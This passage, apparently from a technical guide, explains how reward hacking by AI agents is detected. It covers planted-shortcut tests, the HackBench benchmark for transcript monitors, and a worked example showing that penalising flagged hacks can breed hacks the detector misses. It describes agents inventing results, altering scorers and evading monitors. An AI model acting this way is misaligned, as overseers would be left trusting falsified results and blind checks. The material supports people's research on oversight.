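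Tests with planted shortcuts measure how often an agent takes one kind of shortcut. Roth and colleagues ran four of the same models on two other tests and found hacking rates of 78–100% on *ImpossibleBench* and at most 2% on *EvilGenie*. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked most often with the planted folder and least often on *ImpossibleBench*. A low hacking rate on one test therefore doesn't guarantee that a gain elsewhere is real.

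### Reading the transcript

A transcript records an agent's commands and their results, and sometimes its reasoning, so it can reveal exploits that leave no trace in the finished work. *BenchShield* (2026) found reward hacking in 314 of 456 runs and reports that agents usually did legitimate work before exploiting anything. Scanning the starting files or checking the final answer would not have caught these exploits.

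Transcripts are too long for people to read routinely, so developers have language models read them. Li and colleagues used HackBench to measure how well this works. HackBench is a set of 169 runs in which agents carried out machine-learning research, and every run contains a hack. The median run has 264 commands and more than a million characters, and only one command belongs to the hack.

In 41 runs the agent hacked without any prompting from the researchers. They made the other 128 by editing transcripts of real runs:

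1. They chose a type of hack, such as inventing results or training on the test data.
2. A model inserted commands that carried it out.
3. The model changed later outputs to match, for example by raising a reported score.
4. Two other models checked the result, and people settled their disagreements.

A monitor reads the whole transcript and lists the commands it thinks belong to the hack. Precision is the share of listed commands that are correct. Recall is the share of the hack's commands that the monitor listed. F1 combines them:

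F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

This formula, called the harmonic mean, stays low unless both numbers are fairly high. A monitor that listed all 264 commands in a run with one hacking command would have 100% recall and 0.4% precision. The ordinary average of the two is about 50%, but F1 is 0.8%.

The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, had an F1 of 64.88 out of 100, with a precision of 69.68 and a recall of 72.64. The F1 is lower than the 71.1 those two figures would give because Li and colleagues calculated it for each run and then took the average. Meta's Muse Wonder came second with 61.47, and the other six models scored between 32.33 and 52.99.

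The monitor may be better at spotting cheating runs than its F1 of 64.88 suggests, because it gets 0 for a run if it notices the cheating but lists the wrong command. HackBench contains no honest runs, so it can't show how often a monitor would wrongly flag one. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of cheating runs and 5% of honest ones. If 2% of all runs involve cheating, only 27% of the runs it flags do.

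The 41 natural hacks may also be easier to find than average. GPT-5.6 Sol screened the transcripts before people checked its findings, so the benchmark excludes any natural hacks it missed. The edited runs avoid this problem, but another model wrote their hacks, and an agent hiding its own cheating might do so differently.

### When the detector becomes the target

Adding a working detector to training and penalising every answer it flags gives the loop a new score, which is the old score minus the penalty. An agent can raise this score by cheating less or by cheating in ways the detector misses.

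Suppose 5% of an agent's attempts are hacks that a detector catches, 0.1% are hacks that it misses, and the rest are honest. Caught hacks now score zero, missed hacks get full marks, and honest attempts succeed 30% of the time. Each round of training multiplies each behaviour's share of attempts by its average score, as in the earlier example of an agent learning to hack. The detector finds hacks in 5% of attempts before training and in none after the first round, but after five rounds the hacks it misses make up 30% of all attempts.

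If honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, the hidden hacks reach only 0.2%, and the penalty has done much more good than harm. Penalising detected hacks can therefore be worthwhile, but afterwards a clean result from that detector is very weak evidence that the model isn't hacking. Google reported in October 2026 that when a training run accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning, the model discussed its shortcuts less often, but this did not mean it took fewer.

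A detector can become useless even if nobody trains on it. Sahoo and Shenk also built a score between 0 and 1 for how lawyerly an answer looks, hoping to use it to detect reward hacking. The score depended almost entirely on length, which the proxy also rewarded. Before training, scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. Afterwards, nearly all were close to 0.99, so the score could no longer separate good answers from bad. They conclude that a detector should not share features with the proxy it monitors.

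Choosing between finished models based on their detector readings applies the same pressure more slowly. Developers can reserve at least one detector for measurement and keep it out of both training and selection, as they would a held-out test.

### Matching the check to the failure

| Failure | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|
| The result would have happened anyway | Remove the supposed cause at random in some places or periods, and compare the goal |
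| The winner was lucky | Score it again on fresh cases that played no part in choosing it |
| Further optimisation makes the work worse | Apply a trusted measure to winners from several stages of the search |
| The loop neglects something the score leaves out | Ask experts to grade whole pieces of work, and test features in combination |
| The model has seen the test | Write new questions after its training ends |
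| The agent changes the scorer | Recalculate the score with a clean copy that the agent can't reach |
| The agent takes shortcuts | Plant some and log their use, and read transcripts for others |
| A model judge rewards empty assurances | Ask people to compare versions without labels |
| The model has learned to evade a detector | Use another detector that has had no role in training or selection |
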